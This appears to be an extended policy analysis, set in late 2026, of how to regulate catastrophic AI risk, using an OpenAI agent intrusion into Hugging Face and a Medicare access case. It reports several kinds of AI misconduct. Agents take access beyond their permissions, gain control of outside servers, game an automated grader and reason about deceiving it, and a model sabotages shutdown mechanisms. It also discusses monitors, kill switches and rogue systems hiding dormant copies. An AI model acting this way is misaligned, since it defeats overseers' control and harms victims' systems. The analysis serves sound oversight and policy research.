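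The training pauses of 2026 lasted only weeks, and the companies announced them. They show that developers can slow down, but not that they would do so without the threat of lawsuits, bad publicity or new laws. A long, undisclosed pause that lost a developer customers to a rival would be strong evidence of genuine concern.

### Before and after SB 53

If developers mainly lack the will, their safety practices should improve once a law requires it. California's SB 53 is a poor test because several leading companies already had the safety plans it requires. Zhang and colleagues describe these plans as a voluntary industry practice that governments have increasingly adopted. Counting published plans before and after the law took effect in January would show little change, even if the law made companies follow their plans more closely.

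SB 53's first months give some reason for doubt. Anthropic weakened its policy about eight weeks after the law took effect, which the law permits if the company explains the change. The summer's incidents also happened while the law was in force. It may still have prevented others, but a simple comparison of 2025 with 2026 wouldn't show whether it did, because models became much more capable in the meantime.

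A better study would compare practices the law covers with similar ones it doesn't, at the same companies in the same months. It could also include developers in countries without such a law. For example, according to Zhang and colleagues, the Chinese developer DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for dangerous abilities such as copying themselves, but hasn't published the results. Since DeepSeek can evidently run such tests, a duty to publish might change its behaviour without any new research.

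### How price connects will and knowledge

Developers' will to use safeguards depends partly on what researchers have discovered, because companies are more willing to use cheap ones than expensive ones. Suppose a developer has 20 security incidents a year, each costing $1 million. Fully isolating its test systems would prevent ten of them but cost $30 million a year. The other ten happen because its models ignore limits, and nobody knows how to prevent that.

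The developer doesn't isolate its systems because it would pay at most $10 million to prevent ten incidents, and isolation costs more than that. If penalties raised the cost of each incident to $4 million, it would pay up to $40 million to prevent them. Research could instead cut the cost of isolation to $8 million and produce a training method, costing $25 million a year, that makes models respect limits.

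| Policy | Most the developer would pay for each safeguard | Safeguards it uses | Incidents left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | None | 20 |
| Penalties | $40 million | Isolation | 10 |
| Research | $10 million | Isolation | 10 |
| Both | $40 million | Isolation and new training | 0 |

Penalties alone prevent the same ten incidents as research alone, so an investigator could reasonably blame either a lack of will or a lack of knowledge. The developer refused to pay $30 million for isolation, but nobody had found the $8 million version. The other ten incidents are due to a lack of knowledge until researchers publish the training method, and to a lack of will afterwards, even though the developer's behaviour hasn't changed.

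Ignorance can also weaken the will to cooperate. Mengesha cites experiments in which players must jointly invest enough to avoid a catastrophe, as countries must to avoid dangerous climate change. When players don't know how much is enough, joint investment collapses, even if they understand the stakes and would prefer to cooperate. AI developers face similar uncertainty about which abilities make a model too dangerous. Research that reduced this uncertainty could make them more willing to slow down together, even if it produced no new safeguard.

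### What incident reports would need to record

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in September. If independent investigators sorted even a few hundred of these by cause, policymakers would have much better evidence than a handful of famous failures provides.

For each incident, a report should establish whether a known precaution would have prevented it, what that precaution would have cost and whether other developers were using it. It should also record whether anyone at the company proposed the precaution and, if so, why managers rejected it. If managers rejected a cheap precaution that rivals used, that would point to a lack of will. If several outside experts couldn't name any workable precaution, the company probably lacked the knowledge.

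Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether the employees overlooked the danger or accepted it. Mowshowitz also rejects what he takes to be the company's view, that the problem is mostly an ordinary security matter.

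The independent investigators had only six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the material, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). One investigator said the agents' work was often wrong or missed key details. The assessors OpenAI named in November will have more time but will also face restrictions. The company can withhold information from Apollo Research on grounds such as security or trade secrets, and it will choose which employees Apollo's researchers may interview. Some secrecy is reasonable, but a company that chooses who is interviewed can hide a decision to skip a precaution.

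California's lawsuit against OpenAI might reveal more, since a court can order the company to hand over internal documents, but it also gives employees a reason to say as little as possible. Bonta's office says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but hasn't answered detailed questions about those incidents, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

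To make later investigations easier, developers could log which model ran in every test, how engineers had configured the system and who approved it, much as software companies already record changes to their products. Mengesha also proposes a public registry where developers would state in advance what they would do in specified emergencies. If a company later failed to take a step that it had promised and was able to take, it could hardly claim that it hadn't known what to do.

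Even good reports would be biased if they covered only incidents that someone noticed. Existing safeguards are more likely to detect familiar failures than new ones, so people relying on the reports would probably overestimate how much known remedies could prevent. Investigators could reduce this bias by also examining a random sample of test runs with no reported problems.

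## Whether there would be warning and time to respond

Responders may have only hours to stop an incident, so emergency response depends on three conditions: smaller incidents must come before the catastrophe, so that officials know what to prepare for; someone must notice the catastrophe as it develops; and it must still be possible by then to prevent most of the harm. Resilience depends much less on these conditions. For example, a hospital's backup generator starts during a blackout even if nobody predicted it.

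Two incidents in 2026 have enough known dates to measure the delays. In one, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The other concerned access to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

### Nine days to trace an attack

The dates below come from a technical report by OpenAI, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

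| Date | Event | Days from the start of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents using the internet without permission | About 45 before |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff let the test continue | 14 before |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face | 0–2 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible | 5 |
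| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected its data | 6 |
| 19 July | A new alert makes OpenAI investigate its own network | 8 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were involved and contacts Hugging Face | 9 |
| 23 July | OpenAI's staff report that they have shut down all work with the family of research models involved | 12 |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more version that it had missed | 18 |

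OpenAI also found related activity from 9 July, and counting from then would make the delay in tracing the attack 11 days.

Willison recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of several Hugging Face clusters (groups of linked servers) in under 13 hours. The company took more than 16 times as long to realise that its agents were involved.

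Hugging Face stopped the attack without knowing who was behind it. Its AI-based monitoring detected the intrusion, and its own AI agents then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which the company says would usually take days. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. If the attack ended on Monday 13 July, it was detected on the Saturday. But Hugging Face says in its own notice, published on Thursday, that it detected the attack "earlier this week". The number of hours between the break-in and its detection, which is the most useful figure for judging the response, is therefore still uncertain.

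Safeguards meant to prevent misuse of AI models hindered the response to the attack on Hugging Face. When its staff sent the attack records to leading commercial models for analysis, the safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a responder from an attacker. The staff switched to an open-weight model on their own computers, and now advise other companies to have one ready before an incident. Developers could also approve trusted defenders in advance. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme for such users only after the attack.

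Hugging Face reported the attack to the police but couldn't tell them which model had powered it. That did little harm because nobody was considering retaliation, but it could matter a great deal in a national emergency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise at the think tank RAND in which participants advised the US president during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI system. Officials who had to wait nine days to learn what was behind an attack might retaliate against the wrong country.

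### Deadlines that start too late

The Medicare case took much longer. The access occurred on 18 June. OpenAI learned of it in August, 44 to 74 days later, and the Australian government heard about it on 10 September, 84 days after the access and 10 to 40 days after OpenAI did.

Reporting deadlines normally run from the moment a company discovers an incident. The table below shows whether OpenAI would have met these deadlines if it had reported each incident on the day the victim heard from OpenAI or, for Medicare, on the day the government found out.

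| Rule | Time allowed | Hugging Face | Medicare |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, imminent danger to people | 24 hours | Met | Missed |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | Met | Missed |
| SB 53, other critical safety incidents | 15 days | Met | Missed, unless OpenAI learned of it on or after 26 August |

In both the Hugging Face and Medicare cases, most or all of the delay came before a deadline would have started to run. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day it found the evidence, so even a 24-hour deadline would not have made it act sooner. In the Medicare case, a 72-hour deadline would have saved between 7 and 37 days, but at least 44 days had passed before it would have started.

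If the alert on 27 June had counted as a discovery and started the reporting period, a 72-hour report would have been due on 30 June, 11 days before the attack. A 15-day report would have been due on 12 July, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face.

These comparisons make the laws look better than they are, because it isn't clear that the laws required either incident to be reported. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, although a separate clause covers some models that deceive their developers. The reports also go to California's Office of Emergency Services, which has no duty to pass them to Canberra. A law that required developers to tell the victim would help more in cases like these.

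### Small incidents as warnings

In February 2026, five months before the Hugging Face attack, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, published a system for tracking signs that people might lose control of AI. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, adapted it from the way intelligence agencies watch for threats. They list seven signs:

- scheming, or pursuing hidden goals while appearing to cooperate;
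- manipulating people;
- deceiving people;
- resisting shutdown or correction;
- acquiring money, access or other resources without permission;
- competently pursuing the wrong goal;
- drifting away from safe behaviour over time.

They found evidence of all seven, some from experiments and some from products in use. In one experiment they describe, OpenAI's older o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Clearer instructions reduced this behaviour in later tests but did not eliminate it in every model.

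If all seven signs had already appeared by February, officials can learn little from spotting one about how soon a disaster might come. The institute therefore proposes warning levels from 0 to 5, based on how often the signs appear, whether they appear together, and how much harm results. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the current level.

The Hugging Face attack would be hard to place on this scale. Level 1 covers signs seen only in research or controlled tests, and the attack began in a test. Level 4 covers cases that combine three or more signs, strategic concealment or measurable harm. OpenAI's agents took access without permission, pursued a goal nobody had intended, and sometimes tampered with their own output to fool the automated grader. One official could reasonably rate the attack Level 1 and another Level 4. Rating incidents by where the harm occurs, instead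 of where the system was running, would remove much of the ambiguity.

The attack supports the idea that small incidents come before larger ones. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* dates the behaviour to more than two months before the attack. OpenAI later found that its models had increasingly probed systems outside their tasks during one of the training runs involved. It also found that unsolved tasks were a strong risk factor. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. A developer that knows which tasks may be impossible can monitor agents more closely when they work on those tasks.

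But OpenAI learned most of this by searching old records after it knew what to look for. Outsiders also can't fully check its account of the earlier warnings. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

Staff may also ignore an alert because stopping work is expensive. Suppose a developer receives 1,000 alerts a year, one of which is an early sign of a $50 million incident, and stopping a training run costs $200,000 a day. Stopping for a day after every alert would cost $200 million, four times as much as the incident. An automatic one-hour pause after each alert would cost about $8 million. If pausing gave staff a 50% chance of catching the real warning, it would prevent $25 million in losses on average.

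Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". OpenAI claims that its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Staff could then have prevented it, but only if they had taken the alert more seriously than the one in June. It is also easier to design an alarm for an attack after it has happened.

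These agents were also unusually easy to catch. They wrote openly in their reasoning about deceiving the grader, and OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to fool human reviewers. The first visible incident could be the catastrophe if a system hid its intentions from people and caused no small incidents until it was confident of success, or if terrorists succeeded the first time they released a pathogen.

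### Three catastrophes compared

Whether people have time to act depends on the kind of catastrophe.

| | Speed | Visibility | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on infrastructure | Hours or days | Outages are obvious, but the intruder may hide beforehand | People can restore most services, but not lives or stolen secrets |
| Engineered pandemic | Weeks or months | Doctors see patients only after the disease has begun to spread | People can slow the spread, but can't undo deaths |
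| Loss of control | Anything from minutes to years | The system may hide, or the change may be too gradual to notice | Regaining control is extremely costly or impossible |

**A cyberattack** can happen faster than any official can respond, but its effects are usually easier to repair. OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face could rebuild the servers but couldn't take back the downloaded code. OpenAI could delete its copies, but a criminal would be unlikely to do so. The damage from an attack on a power grid would be harder to repair if it included equipment that takes months to replace, and people who depended on that power might die in the first few days.

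**A pandemic** gives responders more time, but early detection is especially valuable because each day of delay adds more infections than the last. Suppose the number of infections doubles every four days. Waiting 72 hours would multiply it by about 1.7, and waiting 15 days would multiply it by 13. If nobody acted for 84 days, the delay in the Medicare case, a single infection would become about two million. Doctors would notice long before then because people would be ill, whereas a quiet intrusion into a computer system may have no visible effects.

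**Loss of control** is the hardest case for emergency response, and it may happen either too fast or too slowly. Gruetzemacher notes that some events could unfold before people had time to decide what to do. In others, society might come to depend on AI systems over many years until nobody could agree to switch them off, with no obvious day on which to declare an emergency. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues think gradual loss of control is more likely than sudden loss. They warn that by level 4 the systems may already be in use on a large scale, and that at the most serious levels people may have too little time to contain the problem after detecting it.

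Regained control might not last either. Gruetzemacher points out that a hostile system could leave dormant copies on scattered devices and return once officials relaxed their restrictions. OpenAI needed six extra days to find one remaining version of a model on its own computers, even though that version wasn't known to be hiding.

If a system had already spread around the world, the prospects of countering it would be poor. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable or effective. His study is preliminary and covers only measures the United States could take alone and at short notice. Many participants in the exercises that Smith and colleagues describe were similarly pessimistic, though their scenario assumed that the agents had already spread widely.

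The case for emergency response is strong for pandemics, many cyberattacks, and losses of control that someone catches before the system spreads. Emergency response can do little once a system has spread, so policy must rely almost entirely on preventing that from happening.

### Whether warnings change policy

Small incidents can also reduce risk by prompting governments to act before a large one. The Hugging Face attack was a good test of this, because it was serious and well publicised but apparently killed nobody.

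| 2026 | What governments did next | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| July | Members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act | None unless Congress passes them |
| September | The United States and China agreed to set up an incident channel | No limits on developers |
| September | Six companies signed the White House Accord | Voluntary |
| October | Britain announced more money for its AI Security Institute and for defences | Funding, with no new duties for developers |
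| November | California's governor released proposals for testing and emergency shutdowns | None until enacted |
| November | Members of Congress introduced the American AI Security Act | None unless Congress passes it |

The attack didn't cause all of this. For example, the draft of the kill switch bill predated OpenAI's disclosure, and the British money also served other aims. Even if the attack did cause all of it, the result was many proposals, one voluntary agreement and some funding, but no binding federal rules. The kill switch bill was still in committee on 26 November, more than four months after OpenAI's disclosure, according to Broadband Breakfast.

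Officials with existing powers moved faster. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena about five weeks after the disclosure, and California sued within four months. Four months is a short time for Congress to pass a major law, so the attack may still lead to one.

AI companies seem to expect that a much larger event will be needed. Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026) reproduces an Axios report from 9 October that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are privately rehearsing for the public and political backlash to a catastrophe. The executives think the most likely catastrophe is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. Many insiders told Axios they expected a major event within six to 12 months.

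According to the report, this planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. The executives believe regulation can't pass now, but want to influence the laws politicians turn to after a disaster. OpenAI told Axios that its teams work through a range of scenarios and don't treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

The report relies largely on unnamed sources, and the insiders' forecast may be wrong, though it can be checked by October 2027. If the account of the planning is right, the companies are preparing more for the politics of a disaster than for limiting its damage. Briefing a senator is useful, but finding every copy of a runaway agent or getting a water company working again requires separate preparation.

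It could also give the companies a lot of influence over the law. Legislators under pressure to act within days will tend to use whatever draft is ready. One Democratic aide cited Congress's cooperation during COVID-19 and the 2008 financial crisis as evidence that it can act in an emergency, but in both cases it acted after the damage had begun. Legislators who want a better result should prepare and debate their own drafts now, while they have time to find mistakes.

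### What timed exercises could settle

Timed exercises would be a fairly easy way to get better evidence on response times. The Institute for Security and Technology has held two tabletop exercises on AI crises, and RAND has held several, but these mainly test what people would decide, not how long they would take to carry out their decisions.

Outside organisers could release a harmless test agent inside a developer's network without telling the security staff the date. They would record when someone noticed it, when the developer warned the organisation playing the victim, when officials identified the source, and when staff shut down the last copy. Some exercises should begin on a Friday night, since the Hugging Face attack took place over a weekend. Publishing the times and any failures would let others judge whether the response was improving. The organisers could withhold details that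 would help an attacker.

If developers regularly found and stopped unfamiliar agents in much less than the 13-hour benchmark from the July attack, spending on rapid response would look like a good investment. If they succeeded only when the exercise resembled the Hugging Face attack, or still needed days, governments should put more of the money into prevention and resilience. A test agent can hide only as well as its designers can make it hide, so a good result would be weak evidence that developers could catch systems that hide better than anything people can build for a test. A bad result would be more informative, because a team that can't catch the test agent is unlikely to catch a better one.

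Developers' claims about their alarms are also testable. An outside group could mix records from past incidents with thousands of ordinary test runs, hide the labels, and have the monitoring system search them. The group should report how many incidents the system found, how early it found them, and how many false alarms it raised. OpenAI's claim that it would have had more than a day's warning would be a good one to test first.

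Investigators could also use past records to find out how often warnings come before serious incidents. They would search the months before each incident for similar but smaller failures, then check how often such failures led to nothing. Better monitoring could prevent many serious incidents if most had recognisable precursors; otherwise, officials would have to prepare without expecting a warning.

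## How experts rank the instruments, and which can be enacted

Legislators will have to choose policies before exercises and incident records produce good evidence, which may take years. Meanwhile they can consult surveys of experts, though these seem to conflict. Independent audits did well in one survey and badly in another, mainly because the two groups of experts answered different questions.

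### RAND's ranking of 11 measures

*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study in which 24 US-based experts considered 11 categories of measures. The study ran in January and February 2025, but RAND did not publish the results until March 2026.

The experts rated voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks as the most promising categories. They rated mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors as the least promising. They considered most of the categories uncertain in both desirability and feasibility. By the end of the study they had become more doubtful that most of the measures were feasible, and they thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely within five to ten years. President Trump returned to office during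 the study and revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI on his first day, which may explain some of the growing pessimism.

A summary by another publisher, ThinkTankWeekly's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (2026), gives average scores for how well the measures would work: 3.3 for AI developers, 3.0 for users who mean no harm and 2.3 for malicious users. These figures need some caution, because ThinkTankWeekly counts 16 experts instead of 24 (perhaps only those who finished) and reports that they found nearly all the categories desirable, while RAND does not report this. But the order is plausible, since a fine is unlikely to deter a terrorist.

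The ranking can't help a government choose between the three kinds of policy, because it only compares forms of incentive regulation with each other. RAND's summary presents all 11 categories as ways of giving people incentives to reduce risk, and mentions neither research funding nor incident response. The study therefore offers no evidence on whether an audit law would do more good than alignment grants or backup generators for hospitals.

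The ranking also combines two judgements that legislators need to keep separate. A measure could rank low because the experts thought it would do little good, or because they thought Congress would never pass it. Suppose mandatory audits would cut the risk of a catastrophe by 20% but have a 10% chance of becoming law, while voluntary standards would cut it by 3% and have an 80% chance of adoption. The expected reduction is 2% for audits and 2.4% for voluntary standards. If an election raises the audits' chance to 15%, their expected reduction rises to 3% and they rank first, even though they would be no more effective than before.

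An earlier survey suggests that politics explains much of the audits' poor result in RAND's ranking. In 2024, 76 experts assessed 27 measures for effectiveness and technical feasibility. Unlike RAND's panel, they didn't have to predict what Congress would do. Independent audits before release were among the highest ranked, with 62% to 87% agreement depending on the risk, and risk assessments before release received 70% to 86%. The two groups differed in other ways too, and in RAND's panel of 24, two people changing their minds would shift the result by eight percentage points. Even so, RAND's ranking doesn't establish that audits are ineffective.

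### The predictions after nearly two years

The panel's forecast about Congress has held up so far. By early December 2026 Congress had passed no comprehensive law on catastrophic AI risk, even after a summer of serious incidents. But the forecast covers five to ten years, and less than two have gone by.

Romanosky and colleagues expected progress to depend on the states and on voluntary action, and advised decision-makers to concentrate on measures that don't need the federal government. The states did act, but with stricter measures than the panel preferred. California enacted SB 53 seven months after the panel finished. In July 2026, 17 months after the panel finished, Illinois required yearly outside audits, one of the categories the panel had rated least promising. Mandatory audits were therefore easier to enact than the ranking implied, at least in a state legislature. It is still unknown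 whether they reduce risk, because the Illinois audits don't begin until 2028.

The states could do this partly because Congress had declined to stop them. In 2025 the House passed, by one vote, a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. States that kept such rules would have lost access to $500 million in new broadband funding. That July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban, as Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* reports. Dozens of Republican governors and state attorneys general had opposed it, so support for state powers extended beyond people who wanted strict AI rules.

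State legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, or about one in eight, according to Curl and Rozenshtein. The count includes laws on deepfakes and biased decision-making, so while it shows that states will legislate on AI, it is weak evidence that many of them will legislate on catastrophic risk.

The measures the panel liked best had a mixed record in 2026. ThinkTankWeekly lists bounties for finding flaws, safe harbours for researchers and agreed ways of disclosing vulnerabilities as the practical options. These work best on models that outsiders can use. OpenAI had not released the model behind the Hugging Face attack, so no bounty hunter could have tested it. Companies can also abandon voluntary standards. Anthropic abandoned its pledge to pause about a year after the panel finished.

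A better argument for voluntary standards is that they can prepare the way for compulsory ones, for example by giving auditors in Illinois something to measure developers against. Businesses and civil society can also apply pressure without a new law. RAND's *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* draws on interviews and five tabletop exercises to identify how, including by using market pressure to reward safety. A bank could refuse to buy from a developer that doesn't allow outside tests, though it would have to be a large customer to influence the developer.

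### Risks that stay high with mitigation

The 272 experts in the MIT-led Delphi study instead estimated how likely each of 24 types of AI risk was to cause a catastrophe within five years, first if governments and companies added no new safety measures, and then if they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". The study's definition of a catastrophe is far more demanding than California's. The table gives the average estimates that Saeri and colleagues report for five of the risks.

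| Risk | No new measures | Pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% |
| AI used for weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals its makers didn't intend | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition that leads to unsafe releases | 16.6% | 7% |

Environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) also stayed above 10% with the measures. The experts put all 24 risks above 5%.

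The experts expect the measures to remove between about two-fifths and three-fifths of the danger for the risks in the table, which is roughly one halving in the layered model. That would be a large benefit, but many industries would consider the remaining risk intolerable.

The biggest proportional fall is in the risk from competition. People who want to limit the pace of development would expect the reverse, since they argue that moderate measures don't end the race. But the researchers kept the description of the measures short to avoid influencing the answers, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. Some may have assumed that pragmatic efforts included an agreement between developers to slow down, while others may have pictured a few more safety tests.

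The study didn't cover which measures work or how practical they are, so its estimates can't show whether the halving would come from audits, research or better emergency planning. The falls may also partly reflect arithmetic, because a risk that starts higher can fall further.

The absolute percentages are less reliable than the comparison between the two scenarios. The panelists were specialists in AI risk, not people with a record of accurate forecasts, and some had nominated themselves. Each expert rated only risks in their own field, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one, and 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. They used a much stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths instead of 1 million, so the gap doesn't prove that the specialists exaggerated, but it does mean that a government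 shouldn't treat the 12% as an accident rate in a cost-benefit calculation.

The experts gave the most responsibility for dealing with the risks to general-purpose AI developers and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, and much less to users and the public, who are most exposed to harm. In their comments, they argued that the best interventions are preventive and act on a few central companies. This is the study's closest evidence for preferring regulation over preparedness, but the experts were explaining who was responsible, not comparing how much each policy would achieve for its cost. They also identified information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors, which is useful to emergency planners.

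MIT concludes that voluntary action is not enough and that AI needs rules and systems to enforce them, while RAND's panel rated voluntary measures among the most promising. These views can both be right, because the companies under the most competitive pressure most need binding rules but also have the most reason to lobby against them. Saeri and colleagues warn that, for this reason, developers' own safety efforts and government oversight could weaken together. Voluntary measures may then be the easiest to adopt because they require so little of companies.

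### The arithmetic of the new Congress

The elections of November 2026 changed which measures are feasible. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44, when the new Congress meets in January 2027. President Trump, a Republican, can veto bills until January 2029. The table assumes that every Democrat supports a bill and every member votes.

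| Hurdle | Votes needed | Republican votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| End a filibuster (unlimited debate) in the Senate | 60 of 100 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 of 100 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 of 435 | Up to 31 |

A bill with sponsors from both parties could win four Republican senators, but 11 would be hard to find for a bill the president opposes. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* reports that Trump recently wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence". AP adds that he sees the industry as driving the American stock market. He would therefore see a drawback in any rule that investors disliked, even if the companies supported it.

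Democrats also disagree about what they want. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* describes proposals ranging from federal safety standards to a charter for AI companies like the one banks need. Some members want to begin with a pause on advanced AI. Representative Trahan may go ahead with her revised FRONTIER Act without her Republican co-author, which could please more Democrats but make it harder to find those four senators. Democrats disagree about who would write the bills, too. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker of the House, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own authority.

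Voters' wishes are less clear than the result suggests. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring. The share was 65% among Democrats and 39% among Republicans. But the question combined AI with data centres, and voters also approved more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. The 56% could therefore include people who were angry about electricity bills but had no opinion on AI audits.

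The National Law Review predicts that many proposals will not pass before the 2028 elections, and that those on children's online safety and chip export controls have the best chances. Neither kind would require American developers to test their models for catastrophic risks.

Congress can do some things without the president's signature. House Democrats have already asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. From January, their committees will be able to issue subpoenas, which are harder to ignore than a request. A hearing could produce internal evidence of whether managers rejected known precautions, though it can't force a company to fix a model.

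### Obstacles for each instrument

Each instrument needs the agreement of different people, which matters as much as its popularity.

| Instrument | What it needs | Main political obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules | A federal or state law | The veto, and disagreement over design |
| Liability | Existing law, or a new statute for stricter duties | The veto, for the new federal duties |
| Research funding | Money from Congress, usually every year | Other claims on the budget |
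| Defences and response staff | Money and willing agencies | Little public demand before a disaster |
| Shutdown powers | A law | The veto, and fear of abuse |
| Limits on pace | A law, and probably an agreement with China | Opposition from the president, and mistrust abroad |

**Safety rules** have the best prospects in the states. Democrats gained full control of six more states in November and will hold 30 governorships, and according to National Law Review, Congress is now far less likely to override state laws. A rule in one large state can affect a developer's practices everywhere, because writing a different safety plan for each state would be awkward. However, a later Congress could still override the state laws.

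**Liability** depends least on new legislation. Attorneys general in Florida and California have already sued OpenAI under existing law, and Democrats have just won that office in five more states, including Texas and Ohio. Stricter duties would need a statute. Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make developers liable when an AI system causes harm by doing something that would be illegal for a person. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, would let people sue developers and operators over hacking by AI agents. Liability creates no new regulator and costs taxpayers little, which may explain why it appeals to some conservatives who dislike regulation.

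**Research funding** faces neglect more than opposition. The administration that rejects binding rules has requested more money for the federal testing centre. Congress could add research money to one of the large spending bills it must pass to keep the government running, which a president is less likely to veto over a single item. But supporters have to secure the money again each year, whereas a safety law stays in force until someone repeals it. A grant programme also has few defenders when legislators are looking for cuts, because most voters wouldn't notice if it ended.

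Within **preparedness**, spending on defences has support in both parties. Representative Andrew Garbarino, a Republican, told MeriTalk that the parties in Congress should work together to secure federal systems and critical infrastructure, and he wants defenders to have advanced AI tools. In November, members of both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess serious incidents quickly and advise Congress on its response. Members needed no law to form the caucus, but it has no power over companies.

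Shutdown powers are harder to enact because they threaten a company's most valuable product. The AI Kill Switch Act has a Republican sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, who is also a leader of the new caucus. His support should help with the filibuster but doesn't remove the risk of a veto. An administration might more readily accept an emergency power that it controls than a permanent regulator, but the Cato Institute worries about that kind of power.

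**Limits on pace** have gained supporters but are still the least likely to become federal law before 2029. Crowell & Moring reports that Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill that would ban models capable of recursive self-improvement until safeguards are in place and set criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorised systems. Of these limits, only chip controls have broad support. The Republican speaker and Democrat Hakeem Jeffries both want the year-end defence bill to restrict chip sales to China. One proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips, though it wouldn't require American developers to slow down.

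## How much to spend, and on which instrument first

American agencies already have a method for putting a price on safety. They look at how much extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs, or how much people spend on products like smoke alarms. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to save one life on average. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life, and agencies routinely use figures of around $10 million or more.

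At that price, removing a 1% risk of death is worth:

1% × $10 million = $100,000 a person

The $100,000 per person is more than a year of American GDP per person, which is about $85,000. Spending that much can be reasonable because it buys each person a better chance of living another 40 years or so. Spread over 10 to 20 years, it is $5,000 to $10,000 a year. But no government can remove the whole risk just by spending money, so the right budget also depends on how much risk each dollar removes.

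### Jones's model

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, takes it as given that companies will develop advanced AI. In his model, a typical person divides their income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of human extinction. They should keep spending on safety until the last dollar does as much good there as it would if they consumed it. That condition simplifies to:

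s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here s is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, δ is the risk that remains, and v is the value of the rest of a person's life, measured in years of consumption. η is the effectiveness of spending, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With values that Jones considers cautious (η = 0.01, δ = 1% and v = 180), s is 1.8% of GDP.

Jones's main estimate is much higher. He starts with a 1% risk of extinction in ten years' time. He assumes half of that risk cannot be removed at any level of spending, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the rest. If people care only about their own lives, they should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The table shows how the results change when Jones varies one assumption at a time.

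| Assumption changed | Best spending, share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The starting risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The starting risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5% |

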